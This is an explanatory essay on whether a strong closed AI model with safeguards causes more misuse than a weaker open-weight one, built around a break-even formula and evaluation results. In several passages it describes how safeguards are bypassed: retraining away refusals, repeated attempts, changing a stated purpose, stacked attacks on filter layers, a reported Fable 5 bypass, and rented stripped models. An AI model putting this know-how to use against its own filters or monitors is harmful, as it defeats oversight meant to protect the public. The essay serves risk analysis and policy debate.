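# Whether a more capable AI model with better safeguards can cause more misuse than a weaker model with fewer

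## What is being compared: open and closed models, safeguards and misuse

Companies release AI models in two main ways. A closed model runs on its developer's own computers behind several layers of safeguards. An open model is a file that anyone can download, and users can remove its safeguards. In a hypothetical case, five of every hundred people who want help with an attack get what they need from a strong closed model, while all hundred get help from a weaker open model, but the help is not as good. The question is which model leads to more harm.

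Five people with excellent help may do more damage than a hundred with mediocre help, even though the weak model helps twenty times as many people. It is hard to tell which model causes more harm without knowing how useful the help was and whether people could have found it elsewhere. The two models are invented, but real models compare in roughly this way. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a ranking of models by general ability on 1 September 2026, with closed models in the top four places and open models in the next four.

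### Who runs the model and who can stop it

People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, either in a chat window or through an API, which lets other software send the model requests. Because all use passes through this service, the developer can filter and monitor it, ban a customer, or change the model for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, which are the trained numbers that turn a request into an answer, then run the model privately and modify it. They need enough computing power to do this, but nothing further from the developer.

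That last condition creates a middle case. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. People can instead use such a model through a hosting company, and *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article on terrorist misuse of AI, notes that the host is often the developer.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model at a hosting company | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
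|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The developer | The host | The user |
| Who sees the requests | The developer | The host | Only the user |
| Who can ban a user | The developer | The host, from its own service | Nobody |
| Who can change it later | The developer, for everyone | The host, for its own copy | The user, for their own copy |

A host's ban has limited effect because the user can take the same file to another host, and nobody can recall the file. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that the company did not have this option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month.

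Developers of open-weight models publish the weights. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves "open source" for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. The distinction matters little for misuse, because an attacker needs only the weights. Licences also matter little. Some forbid harmful uses, but according to Lambert much of this is untested in court, and a person planning a crime is unlikely to obey a licence.

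The line between closed and open models is also less sharp than it looks in the table. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research synthesis with advisers from over 30 countries, describes seven levels of access. At one level, customers can retrain a closed model through the developer's service, which gives an attacker more control over the model than a chat window does. A closed model's weights could also be stolen. No such theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but Bengio and colleagues doubt that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.

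### The layers, and which of them survive a download

"Safeguards" here means everything a developer does to stop harmful use. Before training, developers can leave dangerous material, such as certain virology papers, out of the training data. Later they train the model to refuse harmful requests. People rate its answers, and it learns to produce the kind they rate highly. Testers also attack the model so that developers can train it against the attacks that worked. This trained refusal is stored in the weights, along with everything else the model has learned.

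Other safeguards sit outside the model, such as filters, which are separate programs that read requests and answers and stop the ones that look dangerous. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a two-stage filter, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The first stage screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Then a classifier, a program that learns from examples to tell dangerous exchanges from innocent ones, checks again. The system blocks risky cybersecurity requests or sends them to a weaker model.

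In monitoring, the developer looks across a customer's requests over time for signs of malicious use and closes the account if it finds them. Identity checks and access rules apply before the customer sends a first request. For example, Anthropic offers one underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has blocks on high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 is for a small number of trusted partners and doesn't have the relevant blocks. An attacker who wants to use Mythos 5 has to become a trusted partner or pose as one.

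Almost none of the outer layers still work once a user has downloaded the model. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but the user can leave them switched off, and nobody can monitor or ban a person running a private copy. Trained refusal is part of the weights, but the user can remove it by training the model further. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training will undo the safeguards of any model. At most, a developer can make removing them tedious. Many attackers don't need to do it themselves, because other people have already produced thousands of text models with the safeguards removed.

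Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 edition, cite evidence that removing harmful examples from the training data is ten times more effective at preventing malicious retraining than defences that developers add afterwards. Filtering has sharply reduced the knowledge of dangerous biology in models in some experiments, but one attempt on gpt-oss did not work. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking at all, because attackers and defenders use so much of the same knowledge.

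The weak model's hundred out of a hundred is therefore a worst case. Some attackers won't find a copy with its safeguards stripped out, or won't manage to run one. Stripping can also damage the model's performance, and a model that never learned the relevant biology can't help much with it. Still, the worst case is plausible. *Guardrails Under Test* reports that when Tech Against Terrorism put harmful requests to two stripped models, one complied with 89 percent of them and the other with all of them.

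### Why safeguards are porous

On a closed model, all the layers of safeguards can work at once, and each is meant to catch what another misses. An update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published between its two editions (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), depicts the layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but a stack may have no hole that runs all the way through.

Each layer of safeguards misses some misuse, for different reasons. Training datasets are too big for anyone to clean completely, and whether a passage is dangerous often depends on who is reading it. Refusal training needs examples of the failures it is supposed to prevent, so developers end up fixing weaknesses that attackers have already found. Monitoring misses some misuse because the misuse looks like ordinary work. Developers can make filters as strict as they like, but strict filters also turn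 away honest customers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes changes that cut the number of biology queries diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. The changes were meant to stop the system from diverting harmless queries, such as questions about lab results. A filter that blocked every query would miss nothing, but no developer uses one, so whatever setting they choose lets some misuse through.

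Suppose a model has three layers of safeguards, and each misses one harmful request in ten. If the layers failed independently, only one harmful request in a thousand would pass all three. More can get through in practice because attackers look for an approach that gets past every layer, and once they find one, the layers fail together. Researchers have shown that attacks built to break each layer in turn can defeat multi-layered systems.

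Calling safeguards porous means only that their failure rate is above zero. That rate varies by request. The Tech Against Terrorism pilot tested 27 models, most of them open-weight with their safeguards still in place. The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. The rate also varies by attacker, since some have more skill, money or patience than others. In the same pilot, changing only the user's stated purpose raised the share of requests that models complied with from 17 to 42 percent. The rate also changes from month to month as attackers discover new bypasses and developers fix them or retune their filters.

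The strong model's "five in a hundred" must therefore be an average over some mix of attackers during some period. It also counts people, not requests. A person whose request fails can try again, so a system that stops 95 percent of harmful requests may stop considerably fewer than 95 percent of attackers.

### Uplift, and gross, marginal and net harm

Uplift is the expected harm an attacker can do with a model's full help, minus the expected harm they can do without it. Expected harm is the size of the damage multiplied by its probability. Suppose someone planning a ransomware attack has a 2 percent chance of causing $10 million of damage unaided, and a 5 percent chance with the strong model's full help. The uplift is 3 percent of $10 million, or $300,000.

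Researchers usually measure something narrower. Tech Against Terrorism, for instance, ran the web searches a competent person might run, pooled the results, and graded how far a model's answer went beyond them. This method deals with the objection that the attacker could have used a search engine, but it measures uplift in information rather than in harm, since a better plan can still fail for lack of money, materials or nerve.

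Gross harm is the total uplift across all attackers who get help from the model. If five ransomware attackers get help from the strong model, its gross harm is $1.5 million.

Marginal harm is the harm a model adds beyond what attackers could already do with everything else available, including other AI models. Suppose the weak model, free to download, would have raised each attacker's chance of success to 4 percent anyway. The strong model then adds one percentage point instead of three, so its marginal harm is $500,000. If the weak model is already in circulation, it is part of the strong model's baseline. If the weak model comes out later, its own marginal harm is measured against what attackers were already getting from the strong one.

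Gross and marginal harm can differ widely. In 2026 someone reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tried, including Kimi K2.7, from a family of open-weight models, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in this result. If the finding is right, the safeguards failed, but an attacker gained almost nothing beyond what downloadable models already offered.

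The marginal harm from releasing a model depends on what attackers can already obtain, so the baseline should include the safeguards on existing models as well as their test scores. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) compared existing models with a version of gpt-oss trained to maximize its capability in biology and cybersecurity. That version fell short of OpenAI's own o3. But o3 was a closed model, so the comparison shows that the capability already existed without showing that attackers could get at it.

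Net harm is harm minus defensive benefit. The same skill that helps a thief find a hole in a program helps the programmer find and close it. In the ransomware example, if defenders used the strong model to prevent $700,000 of damage that they could not have prevented otherwise, its net harm would be negative, even though five attackers got through. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, thinks a similar result is likely in cybersecurity because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software before anyone attacks it. In biology, the harm may exceed the defensive benefit. Bengio and colleagues mention a study in which offence already has the advantage and AI may increase it.

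This comparison starts with misuse alone because defensive benefit is harder to estimate, and people who agree about how much a model helps attackers often disagree about its value to defenders. It considers defensive use only where that would change which model is worse. It covers people who deliberately use a model to do harm, but not models that act against the people running them, which is a separate problem with separate safeguards.

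In late 2026, open models are months behind closed ones. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. Barry finds a longer lag for cybersecurity skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If these lags hold, by about mid-2027 people will be able to download a model close to the best closed models of December 2026.

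## A calculation of when the stronger model does more harm

To find out whether five attackers with excellent help do more damage than a hundred with mediocre help, multiply the number who get help by the harm that the help adds. Real cases need a few more terms. For one kind of harm, such as ransomware, the expected harm that a model adds is

H = N × a × q × (1 − d) × u

The formula is a simplification for this comparison. Nobody has published it in exactly this form, though several published models resemble it.

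| Term | Meaning | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| N | Number of people who want to do this kind of harm | The same for both | The same for both |
| a | Share of them who turn to this model | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| q | Campaign failure rate: the share of those users who get the help they need at some point, retries included | Depends on the safeguards | Near 1 |
| d | Chance that the provider stops an attacker who has got help, before any harm | Depends on the monitoring | Near 0 |
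| u | Uplift: the extra expected harm from the model's full help | Usually higher | Usually lower |

The values for the open model assume that attackers run a private copy without safeguards.

Only attackers whom the provider stops count towards d. The police can catch a criminal who used either model, or no model, and a bank can block the ransom payment, but u already includes those risks because they lower the attacker's chance of success. The formula slightly understates the benefit of closed models. If a developer reports an attacker and the police make an arrest, the arrest also prevents whatever the attacker would have done without AI, which the formula does not count.

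In the ransomware example, the uplift per attacker is $300,000 from the strong model and $200,000 from the weak one. Suppose a hundred attackers turn to each model and monitoring stops nobody. Five get help from the strong closed model, which adds $1.5 million of expected harm. All hundred get help from the weak open model, which adds $20 million. The weak model adds more harm because it helps twenty times as many attackers, while the strong model's uplift per attacker is only one and a half times as large.

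Risk analysts in many industries multiply terms like these. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. Here u includes the last three, so a study that measures only success rates can miss part of the uplift. For example, a model that lets one criminal send ten times as many phishing emails adds harm even if each email works no better than before. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It tentatively estimates that AI raises the risk in seven of them, and that all four factors contribute but none dominates.

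### The break-even failure rate

At some failure rate the two models do equal harm. Above that rate the closed model is worse, and below it the open model is worse. To find this break-even rate, q*, set the two harms equal, with q at 1 and d at 0 for the open model:

N × a_closed × q* × (1 − d) × u_closed = N × a_open × u_open

N is on both sides and cancels. The number of would-be attackers therefore affects how much harm there is, but not which model does more of it. Solving for q* gives

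q* = (a_open × u_open) / (a_closed × u_closed × (1 − d))

If the same share of attackers turns to each model, and monitoring stops nobody, the break-even rate reduces to u_open / u_closed. This is 1/r, where r, the uplift ratio, is the closed model's uplift divided by the open model's. The break-even rate is 20 percent if the closed model's help is five times as harmful as the open model's, and 2 percent if it is fifty times as harmful. A closed model whose safeguards fail for five attackers in a hundred does more harm than the open model only if its help is more than twenty times as harmful.

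In the ransomware example r is 1.5, so the strong model's safeguards would have to fail for 67 percent of attackers for it to do as much harm as the weak model. If they fail for only five in a hundred, the strong model does more harm only if the weak one is almost useless to attackers. Suppose the weak model raised an attacker's chance of success from 2 percent to 2.1 percent. Its uplift would be $10,000 per attacker, and a hundred attackers would add $1 million, less than the strong model's $1.5 million.

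The other terms can matter as much as the ratio. With r at 5, the break-even rate is 20 percent. If the developer catches half of the attackers who get help before they do any harm, the rate rises to 40 percent. If instead twice as many attackers use the closed model as the open one, perhaps because it needs no special hardware, the rate falls to 10 percent. If instead three times as many use the open model because nobody can watch them, the rate rises to 60 percent. The break-even rate can also exceed 100 percent, which means that the closed model does less harm even if its safeguards never work.

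If only the closed model can do the task, the open model's uplift is zero, so the break-even rate is also zero and any leak makes the closed model worse. If both models can do the task fully, r is 1 and the break-even rate is 100 percent, so the closed model can't be worse unless more attackers use it.

Both extremes occur in tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model of June 2026, with the closed Claude Opus 4.6. Both models solved some short hacking tasks every time, so r is about 1 on those tasks. It could be even lower for an attacker with a fixed budget, who could make more attempts with GLM-5.2, at about $6 a task, than with Opus 4.6, at about $15. Similarly, in biology, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)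 reports that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical laboratory knowledge.

The result for the same open model, GLM-5.2, is very different on a long task. AISI has built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from April 2026, completed all 32 steps in six of ten attempts. For an attacker who needs a model to do everything, GLM-5.2's uplift on this task and the break-even rate are both close to zero. Either model is still useful to an attacker who can take over by hand at step 12.

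Long tasks can also turn a modest gap in skill into a large ratio. If an attack works only when every step works, its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose one model succeeds at each step 90 percent of the time and another 80 percent. Over 32 steps, the first succeeds about 3.4 percent of the time and the second about 0.08 percent. If the attacker has no chance unaided, r is 43 and the break-even rate is about 2.3 percent. This calculation assumes that nobody retries a failed step or helps the model past it, but real attackers would do both.

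Some obstacles leave r unchanged. For example, a would-be poisoner with a good plan may still be unable to make the poison. If that step is equally hard with either model, it reduces both uplifts by the same proportion, so the break-even rate does not change. A closed model can therefore be the more harmful of the two even when neither adds much harm.

### Turning a lead in months into a ratio

Testers report scores, and often how many months open models trail closed ones, but they rarely report uplift. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with the tools and models already available.

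With one large assumption, months can stand in for uplift. Suppose the uplift from the best closed model doubles every T months, and the best open model gives the uplift that the best closed model gave g months ago. The closed model's uplift has doubled g/T times since then. So r = 2^(g/T), and with the other terms equal the break-even rate is

q* = 2^(−g/T)

| Closed model's lead | Uplift doubles every 3 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 6 months |
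|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 64% | 71% |
| 6 months | 25% | 41% | 50% |
| 12 months | 6% | 17% | 25% |
| 24 months | 0.4% | 3% | 6% |

For the break-even rate to be 1 percent, the closed model must provide 100 times as much uplift as the weaker model. That takes between six and seven doublings, since six give a ratio of 64 and seven give 128. The closed model would need a lead of about 20 months if uplift doubles every three months, or about 40 months if it doubles every six.

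Measured leads are much shorter. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Barry puts a later model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

The nearest available figures for T are doubling times for a model's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of tasks the model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In February 2026 AISI estimated that time horizons for hacking tasks were doubling every 4.7 months. The firm Lyptus Research estimated 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In January the evaluation group METR (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days for software tasks.

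A lead of four months with a doubling time of 5.7 months gives a break-even rate of 61 percent. A lead of seven months with a doubling time of 89 days gives 19 percent. If uplift grew as fast as these test results, the closed model's safeguards would have to fail for at least 19 percent of attackers before it did more harm than the weaker model.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that harm doubles as fast as test performance. A model that can finish a two-hour hacking task is not twice as harmful as one that can finish a one-hour task. Test scores can also overstate a model's abilities. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and AISI warns that its results don't show how models would do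 against well-defended real systems. For these reasons, harm may double more slowly than test performance. If so, the true ratio is smaller than the table implies, and the break-even rate is higher.

Uplift can also rise suddenly. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed to complete the 32-step attack in ten attempts, while Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten two months later. A smooth curve with a doubling time of several months doesn't fit this change. An open model two months behind at that point could have given far less uplift than the formula assumes to anyone who needed to complete the whole attack.

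### Published calculations of the same kind

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula close to the one here. It multiplies the number of attacks, the chance of success, the harm from each success, and an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The exposure factor corresponds roughly to a, q and (1 − d) together. It is 1 for an ordinary public API and 2 for open weights. For an API with safety filters it is between 0.45 and 0.60, depending on the type of attacker, and for vetted customers it is between 0.001 and 0.09.

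Anterola and colleagues then estimate the yearly harm from cybercrime that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add. Their total is about $136 billion if the model is released as open weights, $39 billion if it is behind a filtered API, and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers have access. A closed model would therefore need more than about 3.5 times the uplift of an open one to do more harm behind a filtered API, and more than 400 times the uplift if only vetted customers could use it. They describe the exposure factors as uncited priors, and no measurement of real safeguards supports these factors yet.

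Their figures also show that a much higher test score can come with a much smaller increase in harm. They credit Mythos Preview with three times as many completions of AISI's 32-step attack as GPT-5.5, but estimate that public access to it would cause only 21 percent more harm ($67.9 billion a year, compared with $55.9 billion). The difference is small because most of the harm comes from phishing, email fraud and other common crimes, for which they assume the same uplift from both models. The break-even rate therefore depends heavily on which crimes are counted. For all cybercrime, r is about 1.2 and the break-even rate is 82 percent, while for only ransomware and data theft against large companies, where they do assume a difference in uplift, r is 3 and the rate is 33 percent.

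The closest precedent for multiplying safeguard failure by capability is a set of software tools from the research organisation FAR.AI, described in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). The tools measure a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying its willingness to answer harmful questions by a proxy for its dangerous knowledge. The safety gap is the difference in this measure between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

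To measure willingness, they had another AI model write 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and an automatic grader judged whether each tested model complied. To measure knowledge, they used the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on related but harmless material. Models rarely refuse these questions, so the test measures knowledge separately from willingness. They tested two families of open-weight models, Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters.

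With safeguards, the Llama-3 models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of the dangerous questions, though one 70-billion-parameter version complied far more often. Without safeguards, models complied with up to 95 percent. Removing the safeguards barely changed scores on the biology part of the knowledge test, which ranged from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama-3 model to about 85 percent for the largest. The product of compliance rate and test score therefore stayed below 0.05 for most protected models at every size, but it rose with size for unprotected ones. The safety gap widened as models grew in both families.

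Dombrowski and colleagues compare each model with itself, but their Llama-3 figures can be used to roughly compare a strong protected model with a weak unprotected one. If the smallest model complies 95 percent of the time without safeguards, multiplying that rate by its score of 55 percent gives 0.52. If the largest model complies 5 percent of the time, its score of 85 percent gives 0.04. On this measure the small model is about twelve times as dangerous, though it has one billion parameters and the large model has 405 billion. The two would be equally dangerous if the large model complied about 61 percent of the time.

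A one-billion-parameter model seems unlikely to be that much more useful to a weapon-maker. The problem is using a multiple-choice score as a proxy for usefulness. Scores can't go above 100 percent, and guessing among four answers already earns 25 percent, so the test compresses large differences in ability into a narrow range. It may show that the large model knows more, but not that only the large model could guide someone through a difficult project.

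Dombrowski and colleagues call the product only a proxy and say it may overstate the danger if models answer truly dangerous questions less well than harmless ones. They also caution that two families may not represent all models, and that models designed to resist tampering might behave differently. One way of removing safeguards made answers to ordinary questions worse by 10 to 30 percentage points, although another left their quality about the same. The compliance figure they report is also a rate per request, whereas q is a rate per attacker.

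### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that an attacker either gets the help they need or doesn't. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) instead measures safeguards by how long they delay an attacker. If an attacker would reach a certain chance of success after 20 days with an unprotected model, and getting past the safeguards takes another 15, they reach the same chance after 35 days with the protected model. Someone who gives up after 30 days gets part of the way. To find the total risk, Clymer and colleagues average the chance of success over the time that attackers are willing to spend, then multiply by the number of attempts and the damage from a success. They call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but it accounts for attackers who give up partway, whom q can count only as successes or failures.

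The formula also uses an average uplift, but the attackers who get past safeguards are unlikely to be average. They may be the most skilled, in which case the model may help them less, or they may be the few people able to turn its advice into a serious attack. If the five who get through gain three times as much as the average attacker would, the closed model's harm triples and its break-even rate falls to a third.

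Adding up the harm from each model separately also ignores time and attackers who can use both models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long people would wait for a substitute if a developer kept a model closed. In the baseline case, sophisticated attackers wait about 1.05 years on average and defenders about 1.43 years. After one year, about 61 percent of those attackers would have a substitute, but only half of the defenders would. Releasing the weights would then add less to the attackers' capability than to the defenders', assuming the model is equally useful to both. Opportunistic attackers, who mostly have no other way to get a similar model, would gain nearly its full uplift. Commey found that open release was the best policy under some assumptions and controlled access under others.

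Expected value is a poor measure of rare, extreme losses. A guaranteed loss of $1 million counts the same as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 trillion, though few governments would treat the two alike, and nobody can estimate the second probability well. Commey addresses part of this problem by letting harm grow more than proportionally with the attackers' lead over defenders. The baseline case also adds a one-time harm for open release, because nobody can recall the copies.

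Defensive use can reverse the result. In the version of the ransomware example where the weak model is almost useless, the strong model adds $1.5 million of harm and the weak one $1 million. If defenders could prevent $700,000 more damage with the strong model than with the weak one, the strong model's net harm would be $200,000 lower. Anterola and colleagues leave defence out of their main estimate, but they calculate that if defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the harm from the most common crimes, their total for public access would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

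## The argument that the stronger closed model does more harm

*GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites Lambert, who wrote in October 2026 that public information ties most existing AI-assisted attacks to closed models, not open ones. A plausible explanation is that the most damaging attacks are often the hardest, so they need the best model available, and a closed service offers that model, with its tools and at full speed, to anyone with an account. The attacker doesn't have to buy hardware, and people who keep trying often get past the safeguards.

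In the formula, this amounts to saying that the uplift ratio r is large, that more attackers turn to the closed model, and that the campaign failure rate q is high. The closed model does more harm when

r × q × (1 − d) × (a_closed / a_open) > 1

The closed model can do more harm even if none of these numbers is extreme. Suppose its help is four times as harmful, its safeguards fail for 30 percent of attackers, monitoring stops 20 percent of those who get through, and twice as many attackers use it as use the open model. Multiplying 4 by 0.3, 0.8 and 2 gives 1.92, so the closed model does almost twice as much harm as the open one. But if only half as many attackers use the closed model as the open one, the product falls to 0.48 and the open model does more harm.

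### Whether the worst attacks need the best model

The evidence for a large r comes mainly from long, difficult tasks, such as the 32-step network attack that Claude Mythos Preview could finish but GLM-5.2 could not. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. Kimi was competitive with the leading closed models on structured cybersecurity tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the skills an attacker needs against a target with no known weakness.

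Attackers also may not have needed a restricted model to get this kind of help. While Anthropic was limiting Mythos Preview to selected partners, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was widely available. Another Lawfare article notes that AISI thought GPT-5.5 might be the better of the two at cybersecurity.

One objection is that closed models don't stay ahead for long. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts GLM-5.2's hacking skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, and its general abilities level with those of GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. The hacking lag is at the short end of AISI's range of four to seven months. If uplift doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated for hacking time horizons, a four-month lead gives a break-even failure rate of about 55 percent, or about 28 percent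 if twice as many attackers use the closed model.

Attackers can also get more out of a weak model by improving the software around it. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, wrote a post called "Finding Zero-Days With Any Model" (a zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker doesn't yet know about). According to Lawfare, Provos used older commercial and open-weight models in a harness, a program that gives models tools and organises their work. This is a good reason to doubt that attackers need the newest model. But it lowers r only if the harness helps the weaker model proportionally more, because an attacker could put the stronger model in the same harness.

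Saxe adds that attackers can train an open model further on attack skills, which could make it more useful to them than a closed one. Overall, r is probably large for some difficult attacks in the months after closed models' abilities jump, but probably much closer to 1 for most common crimes.

### What a closed service saves an attacker

In April 2026, the week Anthropic announced Mythos, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a post in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, set out the practical difficulties of running a very large open model. Lambert estimated that serving a model with 8 trillion parameters would take on the order of a hundred of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, at about $10,000 a day, but he warned readers not to treat these numbers as established facts. The model would also need a harness, and the one for Mythos very likely had innovations that a download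 of the weights would not include.

Far fewer people can afford all this than can download a file. Lambert therefore expected a model like Mythos to give the best attackers better tools without "handing a nuke to every teenager connected to the internet".

That argument was about how little an open release would spread the capability, but it also implies that attackers have a reason to prefer a closed service, since an ordinary account provides the chips and tools along with the model. If this draws more attackers to the closed model, a_closed / a_open rises and the break-even failure rate falls.

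However, an attacker doesn't have to buy hardware to use an open model. *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast episode with Florian Brand, who evaluates AI models, links to two services that rent out open models with their safeguards already removed. Open models can also be cheap to use, as AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed. They can be much smaller than 8 trillion parameters, too. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, so if the number of chips rises in proportion to size, Lambert's estimate would fall to about 35 chips and $3,500 a day.

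Saxe objects more directly that attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because dedicated teams will monitor and block them. This is a judgement about what sensible attackers would do, and developers have documented criminals using Claude and other closed services anyway. But these records can't show which kind of model attackers prefer. A closed model's developer can see misuse and report it, while someone running a private copy of an open model may leave no trace of which model they used, so nobody knows whether a_closed / a_open is above or below 1.

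### Whether safeguards give way to persistence

If safeguards let through 5 percent of harmful requests and each try is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting at least one answer. That is above the 55 percent break-even rate from the four-month lead.

Real attempts are not independent. A filter that blocks a request once will probably block a similar one, and the developer may close the account before the twentieth try. A long attack can take hundreds of requests, so one answer may not be enough. But an attacker who finds a method that works can keep using it.

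*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, offers a reply based on tests. It reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product, and tests of simple techniques are weak evidence of how an attacker who spends weeks looking for a way in would fare. The result is better evidence that q is low for amateurs than that it is low for experts.

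If mostly experts get past the safeguards, the effect on total harm depends on how much they gain. Saxe thinks a skilled team with enough resources can already break into any organisation it wants by traditional methods. If so, the closed model would mainly save experts time, and its safeguards would stop the people who would gain the most new ability from it. This weakens the argument that the closed model does more harm. The argument is stronger if saving time lets an expert attack many more targets, because the formula counts the additional attacks as uplift.

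### More misuse than open models, or less than people feared

Defenders of open models often argue that these models have done less harm than critics predicted. People confuse this with the claim that closed models do more harm than open ones, but neither claim implies the other. Suppose critics expected open models to cause $100 billion of damage a year, but open models cause $10 billion and closed models cause $2 billion. The critics were badly wrong, but open models are still five times as harmful as closed ones.

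Most of what Lambert wrote in 2026 supports the claim about exaggerated fears. In the April post he recalled the alarms when OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and said that both had passed. He expected someone to reproduce a closed lab's capability in an open model 6 to 18 months after the lab had it, and he thought this delay balanced safety and openness well.

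But he took the danger from hacking more seriously than the earlier dangers, because existing software has real weaknesses. He accepted that releasing the weights might become "morally grey" above some level of hacking ability, and that open image models had already crossed a line by enabling non-consensual deepfakes. He was unsure how much special expertise had gone into training Mythos, and how much of the world's important software a few months of private access would let defenders repair.

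The delay was at or below the short end of Lambert's range. The weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Mythos Preview at building working attacks, were public by early September, within five months of Anthropic's announcement. Lambert counts from when a lab first has the capability internally, a date the public doesn't see, so his range may still be right. Defenders without access to Mythos had no more than five months of warning.

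On 6 October, when GLM-5.3 had been available for more than a month, Lambert went further and wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos itself had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He expected that there would have been more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change in the level of risk. He also thought that critics of open models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that current open models would cause substantial harm of a new kind, and that the evidence was going against them. Blanco notes that Lambert also admitted he had much to learn about cybersecurity and thought the true answer would take years to emerge.

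Later that month, researchers and companies disclosed a series of critical vulnerabilities, including PHP2Shell and others in the software platform GitLab. People began to call it "Black October". On 25 October, Lambert and Brand discussed on their podcast whether they had been wrong about open models and hacking.

Five days later, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) wrote that he "largely" stood by his view but was nervous about it. He no longer felt sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry works with software. He also gave more credit to the safety researchers who had spoken of a new era of instability without predicting a catastrophe. He took reports of overstretched emergency security teams as a sign that the system was working, but those reports would also fit the early stages of something worse.

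Part of the disagreement is about what critics had predicted. Lambert quotes the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. A year without serious attacks would be strong evidence against that prediction. Anthropic said only, in its announcement, that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe", and a month or two without serious attacks hardly tests that claim. The events of October don't settle the matter either, because a rise in disclosed vulnerabilities doesn't show whether attackers or defenders found them first, or whether they used open or closed models.

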